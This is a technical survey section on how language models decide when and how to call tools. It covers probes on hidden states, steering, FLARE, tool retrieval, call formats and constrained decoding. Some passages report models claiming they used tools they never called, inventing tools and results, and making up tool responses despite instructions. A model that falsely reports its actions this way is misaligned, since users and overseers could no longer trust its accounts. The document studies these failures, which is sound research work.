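Cheng and colleagues first asked their models to answer only yes or no to whether a tool was necessary, and then told them to answer the original question. They compared the yes-or-no answers with the ten-run test using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On arithmetic, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to all 817 factual questions, although by the ten-run test it needed help on 228 of them.

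Asking the models first whether they needed a tool also changed whether they called one on 18% to 49% of questions, depending on the model and the subject, compared with giving them only the question. A model's stated need is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in an ordinary application, where it isn't asked. Sun and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations predicted need much better than the model's own written assessment.

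### How far the small-model results carry over

Larger models do sometimes call tools unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 used a calculator on two thirds of multiplication problems it could almost always solve without one, and on every problem in a harder set that it solved 81% of the time without a calculator.

Training may be one cause of unnecessary tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models misjudge what they already know, and that rewarding only a correct final answer encourages unnecessary calls because the reward doesn't penalize them. Balancing the reward signals during training reduced these calls by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion weights and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, without a loss of accuracy. Larger models trained with the same kind of reward would have the same incentive, but the companies that make them don't publish enough detail to check whether they use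 it.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied searches that cannot supply an answer, a kind of unnecessary call that the ten-run test was not designed for. Half of its 1,188 questions were unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", and the model was supposed to decline them. Search raised o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions from 62.5% to 73.2%, but lowered its rate of correctly declining from 52.3% to 49.2%. When the maximum number of searches was varied from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven.

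Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its overall accuracy (60.4% to 60.0%) but nearly tripled its weighted token count per correct response. This count includes the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search. High effort produces more tokens by design, so the increase doesn't show that the model searched more.

Other small-model results probably carry over less well. The large accuracy losses from "use sparingly" had almost disappeared in Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model needs fewer tool calls. The Llama collapse seems unlikely in models that have learned to alternate between reasoning and calling tools, as Anthropic's current ones have. Whether a model calls tools too often or too rarely can also change from one release to the next. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, tends to answer from memory at low effort, though Anthropic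 doesn't report how often this happens. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.5.

A developer can measure how often the model misjudges its need for a tool by running a few hundred real tasks three times: once without the tool, once with the tool required, and once with the model free to choose. Comparing the first two runs shows which tasks the tool helps with, and the third shows whether the model calls it on those tasks. If the model's answers vary, repeating each run reduces the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a need for the tool.

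## Deciding from the model's internal signals

A model's written statement about whether it needs a tool is a poor guide. A harness with access to the numbers a model computes but doesn't output can decide on a tool call itself, without waiting for a trigger string or changing the weights. The useful numbers are the probability the model gives to each possible next token and the hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

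### Searching when a drafted sentence is uncertain

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which uses token probabilities to decide when to search. It works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any search results for it.
2. The harness checks the probability of every token in the draft. If all of them are at least θ, a threshold between 0 and 1, the sentence stays.
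3. If any token falls below θ, the harness turns the draft into a search query and puts the pages it finds at the start of the model's input.
4. The model writes the sentence again with those pages in view.

The harness never searches when θ = 0 and searches for every sentence when θ = 1. The team chose 0.8 for three of its four tasks and 0.4 for the fourth, StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water.

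A single token below θ triggers a search, so long sentences are more likely to trigger one than short sentences. If each token had an independent 5% chance of falling below θ (an invented figure), a 20-token sentence would trigger a search 64% of the time. In the experiments, FLARE ran a search for 30% to 60% of sentences, depending on the task.

A draft can contain the error that the search should correct. If the model wrongly writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return misleading pages. FLARE therefore deletes from the query any tokens with a probability below 0.4, or has a second model write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

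The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, now obsolete. On 500 two-step questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, it got 28.2% right without search, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On StrategyQA, a single search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other tests, one with very short replies and one with long, open-ended answers.

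A low probability shows only that the model had plausible alternatives, which may differ just in wording. Reasoning traces contain many points where several phrasings are equally natural, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably trigger many unnecessary searches. FLARE also misses errors that the model writes with high probability.

### Raising the probability of a trigger token

Jiang and colleagues also tried a version whose prompt taught the model to write the trigger string "[Search(query)]". The model wrote too few queries, so they added 2.0 to the logit of the opening bracket. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities, and adding 2.0 multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4.

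In the earlier example of a long trace, this adjustment would raise the token's probability at each of 200 sentence boundaries from 0.001 to about 0.0073, and the chance of at least one call from 18% to 77%. But it raises the bracket's probability everywhere, including where the model would use it for a list or an interval. Too many queries also disrupted the answers, so after each one the harness removed the query from the text and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens. Toolformer's decoding rule, which a later section describes, also makes calls more likely.

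Even with these adjustments, the trigger-string version scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, well below the 51.0% of the version that watched the probabilities.

For a model with native tool calling, the token to watch is the reserved token that opens a call. Cheng and colleagues compare it with its strongest competitor:

*P*(call) = *p*(tool token) ÷ [*p*(tool token) + *p*(best other token)]

If the harness always picks the most probable token, the model makes a call whenever *P*(call) is above 0.5. With probabilities of 0.2 for the tool token and 0.3 for its best rival, *P*(call) is 0.4 and the model answers directly. Adding 2.0 to the tool token's logit would raise *P*(call) to 0.83. The same addition would produce a call whenever the original *P*(call) was above about 0.12.

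A developer can get a similar effect by changing the hidden states. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, ranked a few thousand questions by the probability of the tool-call token. They averaged the hidden states for the top group and for the bottom group, and took the difference as a direction, *v*. While the model runs, the program adds α*v* to the hidden states at one layer, where α sets the strength and can be negative.

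With α = −2, all five models stopped calling tools. With α = +2, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 82% of questions, up from 7%, and the other four called one on every question. Extra calls helped on questions about obscure people and things, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% with no searches to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question.

Chen and colleagues describe the control as selective, because the added calls fell mostly on obscure facts. It can be selective only at moderate strengths, since a model that calls a tool on every question is not choosing when to call. Strong steering also made Qwen3-4B write malformed calls, starting at α = +3, and made two other models invent tool names.

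The effect depends on the direction. *ASA* (2026) applied the idea to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. It reports that adding its direction at full strength raised the probability of the tool trigger by 5.5 points on average, subtracting it lowered the probability by the same amount, and a random direction changed almost nothing.

### A probe for the model's view of its own limits

A fixed push makes a model more or less likely to call a tool on every question. To treat questions differently, the harness needs a signal of whether each one needs a tool. A probe can supply that signal, using a small classifier or scoring rule that predicts some property of the situation from the model's hidden states.

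Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a probe, MeCo, in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. They ran the model on the same question and answer under two instructions, one that asked it to be aware of its own limits and one that did not, and recorded the difference in hidden states. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, then gave one direction per layer. A token's score is its position along that direction.

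In use, the model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool. MeCo scores that word and compares the score with a threshold. It uses separate thresholds for "Yes" and "No" because the scores of different words are not comparable. A weak "Yes" can lead to a decision not to call a tool.

The gain depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows how often the decision matched the label on Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 queries. The long prompt included five examples and reasons for using tools.

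| Model and prompt | The model's own answer | Probability of "Yes" with a fitted threshold | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, short prompt | 58.3% | 62.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, long prompt | 61.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, short prompt | 68.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, long prompt | 84.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |

For the larger model, a better prompt helped more than adding the probe. The labels were the same for every model, and the tests did not run any tools, so the results do not show whether the decisions led to better answers.

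### The When2Tool probe, step by step

Sun and colleagues trained their probe on each model's own successes and failures. They used 900 training tasks from their When2Tool benchmark.

1. **Labels.** The model attempts each task without tools. A correct answer gives the label 0 (no tool needed), and a wrong one gives 1 (tool needed).
2. **Features.** The harness records the hidden states at the last token of the input, before the model writes anything, and joins those of all layers into one list. For Qwen3-4B the list has 94,720 numbers.
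3. **Classifier.** Logistic regression learns a weight for each number. For a new task it produces a weighted sum *z*, which is high when the task resembles those the model failed.
4. **Probability.** The harness computes *p* = σ(*z*/*T*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *T* is a constant, set to 2.
5. **Decision.** If *p* is below a threshold τ, the harness starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there.

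If *z* is 1.5, then *p* is σ(0.75), or about 0.68. The harness inserts the sentence in favour of using a tool when τ = 0.5, and the sentence against using one when τ = 0.7. Raising τ therefore reduces the number of calls. Sun and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their text, but their tables match the rule. On 2,250 test tasks, Qwen3-4B made 2,216 calls at τ = 0.1, 1,309 at 0.5 and 657 at 0.9, and its accuracy was 91.1%, 88.5% and 74.7% respectively.

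The constant *T* adds no information, because the rule *p* < τ is the same as *z* < *T* · ln(τ/(1 − τ)). *T* only changes the cutoff on *z* that each τ corresponds to, and at τ = 0.5 the cutoff is zero for any *T*.

Sun and colleagues measure the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random task that doesn't. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The six models' probes had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96, and each stayed above 0.81 even with only 90 labelled tasks.

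Part of this success may come from how hard the tasks look. A classifier could learn that multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is hard without detecting anything about the model's abilities. To test this, the team trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At τ = 0.7, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task using this probe, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 using the original. The model's own record therefore seems to add information beyond task difficulty, but the team does not claim that its probe is independent of surface difficulty.

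### Savings and failures by model

At τ = 0.5, the method cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, averaged over the six models. The individual results vary much more than those averages suggest:

| Model | Calls by default | Calls with the probe | Accuracy by default | Accuracy with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 2,128 | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 1,309 | 89.2% | 88.5% |
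| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,227 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 1,155 | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 2,381 | 79.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 2,871 | 83.1% | 88.3% |

The choice of inserted sentence made little difference to how often Llama-3.3-70B called a tool. As τ went from 0.1 to 0.9, its calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, although the probe recommended a tool far less often. Its gain of 5.2 points therefore can't come from the probe's predictions. Starting the reply with either sentence seems to have been enough to change its behaviour. The other five models lost about 3.1 points on average.

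Llama-3.1-8B lost about ten points at τ = 0.5 and slightly more at τ = 0.1, where the harness nearly always inserted the sentence favouring a tool. Here too, the inserted text itself seems to cause most of the loss.

The team also tried a stricter insertion, in which the harness forces the model's choice by writing the opening characters of a tool call or of a boxed final answer, much as START's hints open a code block. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 79.9% at τ = 0.1, about the same as its default. Llama-3.3-70B began to respond to τ, but its accuracy fell to 56.0% at τ = 0.5. Qwen3-4B also did worse with the strict version at that threshold (81.7%, against 88.5% with the sentence). A model that has to start with the final answer can't work through the problem first or override a wrong prediction.

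Cheng and colleagues instead trained a probe on labels they derived from ten runs without tools. The harness forced the tool-call token when the probe predicted that a tool was necessary and blocked the token otherwise. Qwen3-8B's share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. These figures do not measure answer accuracy, so they do not show whether the forced calls helped.

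### Simpler signals and real searches

A probe is worth the trouble only if it beats signals that are easier to get. Sun and colleagues tested three on Qwen3-4B, using each one to choose between the same two inserted sentences. Two of them can be compared with the probe at almost equal numbers of calls:

| Signal | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 90.4% | 0.759 |
| Probability of "No" when asked if it can solve the task without tools | 87.1% | 0.757 |
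| Probability of the tool-call token | 85.6% | 0.760 |

The tool-call token's probability did worst, probably because it measures how inclined the model is to make a call, and that inclination is what needs correcting. The third alternative was a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the model wrote itself. The model gave so many tasks the same score that the harness could hardly adjust the number of calls, which dropped straight from 1.03 per task to 0.52.

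The team also tested the method on six sets of questions with a search tool, again using Qwen3-4B. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searches fell by 56%, from 670 to 297 across 250 questions, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. Searches fell less on simpler questions, by 20% on TriviaQA and by 6% on Natural Questions, where accuracy also fell by 2.8 points.

The 56% is a best case. The team trained a new probe on half of each question set and tested it on the other half, and the figure comes from the most favourable threshold. Without retraining, the original When2Tool probe had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.80 on these questions, and the team does not report how many searches it would have saved. The prompt that called tool use mandatory was nearly as effective as the new probe, because it unexpectedly made this model search less. It brought the searches on 2WikiMultihopQA down to 312, with 36.0% accuracy.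 On HotpotQA it saved slightly more searches than the probe, but the probe got seven more questions right out of 250.

### Reasoning models and the gap between need and action

The When2Tool probe decides once, before the model has written anything. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it calls a tool, so an early reading could be out of date by then. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested how early a probe can predict whether a reasoning model will call a tool. For Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe at the last point before the reasoning trace did so with an AUROC above 0.9. Accuracy fell early in the trace and recovered by its end. The first prediction matched the last in over 80% of cases.

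The team then changed the hidden states to push the decision the other way. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B made a tool call in 62% of the cases on one benchmark where it had previously made none. In one example, the user asked to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control. The unmodified model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Much of the reasoning trace may therefore justify a choice that was already likely given the hidden states, though steering did not change the outcome in many other cases.

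This probe predicts whether the model will call a tool, whereas the When2Tool probe predicts whether it should. Cheng and colleagues trained both kinds on the same models, and both worked. But the two probes' directions were almost at right angles in the late layers at the last input token, where the model settles on its next token. Movement along one direction is therefore little guide to movement along the other. In most of the wrong decisions they traced, the need probe was right and the model did the opposite.

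Probe results do not establish that models recognise when they need tools but fail to act on it, which is what Cheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues conclude. A probe is trained on labels, so it can combine clues, such as the length of a sum, that the model never uses to judge whether it needs a tool. The need probes were weaker on factual questions, where the wording reveals little about difficulty, which is consistent with the probes relying on such clues.

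### Labelled data and access to the model

The method that Sun and colleagues call training-free keeps the language model frozen, but it isn't prompt-only tool calling, because it learns from up to 900 tasks with checkable answers. Its probe trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, but the labels are specific to one model, so a developer who switches models has to collect them again. The method still has an advantage over fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples built from the same 900 tasks, its accuracy rose by about two points and it made no fewer tool calls.

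The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Probabilities of the tokens it writes | Some questions for choosing θ |
| Raising a trigger token | Control over token scores | Some questions for choosing the increase |
| Chen and colleagues' steering | Ability to change hidden states | A few thousand questions without labels |
| MeCo | Ability to read hidden states | Example queries and answers, and labelled queries for the thresholds |
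| When2Tool probe | Ability to read hidden states and start the reply | 90 to 900 tasks with known answers |

FLARE worked through OpenAI's public interface in 2023 because its rule needs only the probabilities of visible text. MeCo needs the model's internal states, which OpenAI does not expose for GPT-4-turbo, so Li, Li and colleagues could not apply it to that model. They couldn't calculate the simpler "Yes" score for it either. Providers of today's hosted reasoning models also hide the trace, so an outside harness can't check its tokens for doubt. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects a reply that the developer has started, which rules out using the steering sentences with it.

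These limits don't apply to developers who run an open-weight model themselves. The When2Tool probe adds less than a millisecond per task, because the model has to compute the hidden states of its input anyway.

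## Choosing the right tool and writing a valid call

A model that rightly decides to call a tool can still get the call wrong in three ways:

| Failure | Example | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The user asks about the weather, and the model calls a calculator | Runs the calculator, because the request is valid |
| Invented tool | The model calls get_current_time, which isn't on its list | Rejects the unknown name |
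| Malformed call | The model leaves out a closing brace or a required input | Reports an error |

The last two are easy to catch if the harness checks for them. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls, has a typical set of rules for prompted calls. The model must write one line that begins with "Action:" and contains a JSON object. The program running the tools rejects the call if the JSON is malformed, a required input is missing or a value has the wrong type. A harness can send such an error back and let the model try again. When the model picks the wrong tool, no error appears, and the model continues from an irrelevant result.

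### Inventing a tool when none fits

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when they lack the tool they need. The researchers collected 296 tools and wrote two questions for each that only that tool could answer. In one task, the user asks for the tool by name, but the prompt lists no tools. In the other, the user describes a need, and the prompt lists only an irrelevant "distractor" tool. In both tasks, the correct response is to say that no suitable tool is available. DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers, and it also counted a model as wrong if it made up an answer without mentioning a tool.

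One user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to get the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called get_restaurant_address. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". It had never written a tool request, so a harness that checks tool names would have had nothing to reject.

The table gives the share of wrong responses for eight pairs of models. Each pair has a model without reasoning and a version that reasons, either because it was trained further or because the user switched reasoning on.

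| Model pair | No tool: without reasoning | No tool: with reasoning | Distractor: without reasoning | Distractor: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, R1-distilled version | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-distilled version | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
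| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2, thinking version | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

Error rates are higher with reasoning in every pair, although some of the differences are tiny. Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is a difference of four questions. The largest models rarely claim to have a tool when the prompt lists none, but an irrelevant tool still misleads them fairly often. The prompt for that task may contribute, since it has long instructions for calling functions but none for when no function fits.

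Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on synthetic tool tasks. Its average reward on those tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its error rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tool and from 54.7% to 100% with a distractor. Its score on an instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, so the model had not simply stopped following instructions.

They attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. When they repeated the training without asking the model to think first, the error rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. But that model's reward reached only 0.28, so it had also learned much less about using tools, and either difference could explain the smaller rise. Better evidence comes from another run, in which training the model to reason about school mathematics problems, without tools, also raised its rate of invented tools.

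Yin and colleagues told the reinforcement-trained model, "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you," but the instruction hardly helped. Errors fell from 90.2% to 87.5% with no tool and from 100% to 98.9% with a distractor. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rates more, to 55.8% and 71.4%, but it also reduced the reward on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

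This was a hard test for prompting because the team tried one sentence on one small model that was already failing almost every time. The sentence also doesn't forbid misusing the distractor, which the prompt does provide. Telling the model to say when no listed tool fits might work better, particularly on the larger models, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Long lists of tools

Picking the right tool gets harder as the list grows. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured this with every tool's definition in the prompt. On ToolBench, a collection of public programming interfaces, the model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% of the time from 640. With tools from Alibaba's cloud service, the definitions no longer fit in the model's input at 752 tools.

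*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked anything.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program compares the request with the tool descriptions and gives the model only the closest matches. In the Alibaba study, one such method still led to the right tool 81.6% of the time with 3,616 tools available, compared with 72.1% and 70.6% for two older retrieval methods. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieving a few of 121 tools cut the tokens spent on definitions by over 99%. When the search program returned a single tool, that tool was a correct one 92.1% of the time.

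The 92.1% measures how often the search program chose a suitable tool, so it doesn't show that models call tools more accurately when they have fewer to choose from, as the paper suggests. In the other 8% of cases, the model receives one unsuitable tool, which is the distractor task from *The Reasoning Trap*. Retrieval therefore makes it more important that a model can recognise when none of its tools fit.

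Showing the model more candidates reduces the risk of missing the right tool, but it soon shrinks the advantage of searching over picking at random. Suppose that 4 of 58 tools suit a request and the harness shows the model 20. A random 20 would include at least one suitable tool 83% of the time, so a search program with a 99% success rate at this setting adds much less than that figure suggests. *The 99% Success Paradox* makes this argument in general terms and reports that models were 10 to 16 points less accurate when they received 100 retrieved items instead of 10.

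Near-duplicate tools make it harder both to retrieve the right tool and to choose it. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes made problem-solving worse. It attributes this to similar tools, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushing the right one out of the search results. If the search does return the right tool, the model still has to distinguish it from the similar ones.

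A model can also search for tools itself, over several turns, so that it can try other words when the first results look wrong. *ToolSearcher* (2026) compared this with a single retrieval, using a small frozen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | 4,000 tools | 8,000 tools |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 0.496 | 0.415 |
| Several searches by the frozen model | 0.573 | 0.520 |
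| Several searches after reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 0.690 | 0.643 |

Searching on demand helped more when the library was larger, but it did not stop the decline. Training the model to search helped more than letting the frozen model search repeatedly.

### Why JSON breaks inside a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is a bad place to look for a strict format, because the model may draft a call there, reject it and draft another. Qwen's documentation warns against using tool-call templates based on stop words, "such as ReAct", with reasoning models like Qwen3, because the model may write the stop words in its thoughts, which can lead to unexpected behaviour.

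A ReAct harness, for example, usually stops the model at "Observation:", where the tool's result belongs. A reasoning model working on a number puzzle might write "Observation: both numbers are even" in its trace, and the harness would then stop it and try to read a call that it hadn't written. Search-o1's strings are stop words too, though they are less likely to appear by accident. Qwen gives no figure for how often such false stops happen. For Qwen3, it recommends the Hermes format, in which the call is a JSON object between two tags.

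JSON adds a difficulty of its own when an input contains code. Suppose the model wants to run this line of Python:

```
print("total\n42")
```

In a JSON call, it has to write:

```
{"code": "print(\"total\\n42\")"}
```

The three extra backslashes are necessary because JSON uses quotation marks to mark where strings begin and end, and backslashes to escape characters. If the model omits the backslashes before the quotation marks, the JSON string ends early and the harness can't parse the call. If it writes only one backslash before the n, the JSON is valid, but parsing turns \n into a real line break in the middle of the Python string, and Python rejects the program. Longer programs contain many places where the model can make these mistakes.

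The developers of GLM-4.5, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, gave this as their reason for abandoning JSON. They wrapped each input's name and value in separate tags, so that most code could appear as it is, and reported that calls worked as well as before. *从近期开源模型看工具调用格式的分化*, an October 2025 article on how the formats of open models have diverged, compares theirs with several others:

| Model | How it writes a call |
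|---|---|
| Qwen3 | One JSON object with both the tool's name and its inputs |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2 | The name, then a reserved token, then the inputs in JSON |
| gpt-oss | The name in the header of a message, with the inputs in JSON as its body |
| GLM-4.5 | The name, then each input in its own pair of tags |

According to the same article, DeepSeek-V3.1 makes ordinary tool calls only with its reasoning switched off. Search is an exception, with a special format for calls made during reasoning. A developer who wants tool calls inside the reasoning trace therefore can't assume that a model's trained format works there.

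### Choosing tools in plain language

If strict formats cause errors, a model might choose tools better in ordinary words. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) had the model think briefly and then write the name of every available tool followed by YES or NO. A simple program read the list and ran the tools marked YES.

They compared this with each model's native tool calling in two invented settings, customer service for a music venue and a mental-health assistant. Each setting had 16 user messages, and a response counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right tools. Across ten models, accuracy was 69.1% with native calls and 87.5% with the list. Open-weight models gained 26.1 percentage points and closed models gained 10.6.

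However, part of the gain could come from differences other than the format. The list makes the model consider every tool in turn, and the researchers found that native calls failed more often on messages that needed several tools. The list also separates choosing tools from writing the reply.

In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models. The list again did better on average, 62.3% against 47.4%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went from 31.0% to 55.0%. But GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points, and three models did worse with the list, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 82.1% to 48.3% on incomplete data.

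The replication also reports 755 errors with native calls and 51 with the list. Two models produced 627 of the 755. One of them, Mistral-7B, has no native tool calling, so it failed in all 320 trials. Somma and colleagues set a model's accuracy to zero wherever nearly all its trials ended in errors. Without that correction, the native average would be 51.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the oddest result. With native calls, it scored 18.8% here and 85% in the original study, on the same scenarios. Its score with the list was also far lower, at 61.9% against 94%. Somma and colleagues suspect the cause is how they accessed the model. Because two runs of nearly the same test differed so much, the size of the average gain isn't very reliable. The pattern across models, that the list helps most where native calling is weak or missing, is more believable.

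Neither study tested tools that take inputs. A YES answer can't specify a search query or a date, so a developer would still need some format for those.

### Prompted and native calls on the Berkeley leaderboard

For much of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a program checks both the function name and the inputs of each call against a reference answer. It parses the call first, so differences in spacing don't matter. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the current fourth version adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes another category, "irrelevance" prompts, which offer only functions that don't fit the request, so the right answer is to make no call.

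The test supports prompted calls, which a program extracts from the model's plain text, and native calls, which appear in dedicated fields.

Published scores often don't show the difference between the modes. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran both modes when a model supported them and reported only the better result. That is a sensible way to rank models, but it makes the gap in version 4 hard to express as a single number.

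Comparisons of native and prompted tool calling on the same model give mixed results. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 74.8 with native calls and 78.5 with prompted ones on the leaderboard's second version. When the model reasoned before each call, the scores were nearly equal (78.8 and 78.7).

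The opposite happened to Claude Sonnet 4 in *MCPVerse* (2025), a different benchmark built from real tools. With a short list of tools, it scored 62.3 with native calls and 35.6 with prompted ones. With a longer list, it scored 62.4 and 15.1. *MCPVerse* attributes the gap to a mismatch between its prompt's format and the one Claude had learned. In over 70% of cases, Claude made up the tool's response, despite instructions not to. A harness that stopped the model at the end of each call would probably have prevented much of that, so part of the gap may be due to the harness used. Qwen3-30B-A3B did slightly better with prompted calls on both lists.

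The way a developer prompts can matter more than whether the model uses prompted or native calling. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tried two methods on Google's Gemma-3 models, which have no native mode. On the leaderboard's simple questions, which offer one function, the 12-billion-weight model scored 77.3% with ordinary prompting and 93.2% with the paper's own method. The 1-billion-weight model's score fell from 43.5% to 21.8% with the paper's method. A measured gap between prompted and native calling therefore depends partly on how good the prompt was.

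### Constrained decoding after a trigger

A developer who controls token sampling can rule out most malformed calls with constrained decoding. Before sampling each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero. Requiring the whole response to be JSON would leave no room for reasoning, so the harness needs a way to apply the constraint only to the call.

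XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage*, the manual of a widely used constrained-decoding library, describes such a switch. The following example adapts one from the manual, with an invented trigger string and two tools:

```
{
  "type": "triggered_tags",
  "triggers": ["[call:"],
  "tags": [
    {"type": "tag",
     "begin": "[call:get_weather]",
     "end": "[/call]",
     "content": {"type": "json_schema", "json_schema": {
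        "required": ["city"],
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"city": {"type": "string"}}}}},
    {"type": "tag",
     "begin": "[call:get_time]",
     "end": "[/call]",
     "content": {"type": "json_schema", "json_schema": {
        "required": ["timezone"],
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"timezone": {"type": "string"}}}}}
  ]
}
```

While the model writes, this works as follows:

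1. The model writes freely, and the library only watches for "[call:".
2. Once that string appears, the text can continue only with "get_weather]" or "get_time]".
3. After "get_weather]", the model has to write a JSON object with an input called "city". The library dictates the braces, the quotation marks and the word "city". The model chooses the city.
4. When the object is complete, only "[/call]" can follow.
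5. The model may write freely again until the next trigger. In a loop like Search-o1's, the harness would stop it here and run the tool.

A similar recipe in the manual lets the model reason freely and constrains only the calls after the trace. To constrain calls inside the trace, a developer can put the structure above within the reasoning tags, and the library then uses the closing tag to detect the end of the reasoning.

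Some settings weaken the guarantee. An option that lets the model write inputs in any order also stops the library from checking which inputs are present, so a call that gives one input twice and omits another can pass. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* explains that, by default, the library lets a model spell out a reserved token using ordinary tokens, and a parser that searches for the reserved token's ID will miss the call. The token_markers setting prevents this. A call can also remain unfinished if the model reaches its output limit.

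Even a valid call may name the wrong tool, and constrained decoding can cause that error. Suppose a task requires a restaurant's address, and the model gives a probability of 0.90 to a nonexistent tool called get_restaurant_address, 0.08 to get_weather and 0.02 to get_time (invented figures). The decoding library blocks the nonexistent name and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, so the model will most likely call get_weather. The harness will run that call because it is valid. Without the constraint, it would have rejected an unknown name and could have reported the error to the model.

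The constraint also doesn't ensure that the model calls a tool at the right time. If the model never writes the trigger, the library does nothing. If the model writes the trigger while only discussing how it might call a tool, the library forces it to complete the call, and the harness will run it. XGrammar can also require at least one call, but then the model can't answer directly.

A developer can let the model abstain within the required format by adding a tool that does nothing, called no_suitable_tool for instance, with a single input for the reason. The harness can then return a message that no tool was run. This doesn't make the model better at noticing that no tool fits, so the setup would need testing on requests that the listed tools can't handle.

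## Returning the tool's result to the reasoning

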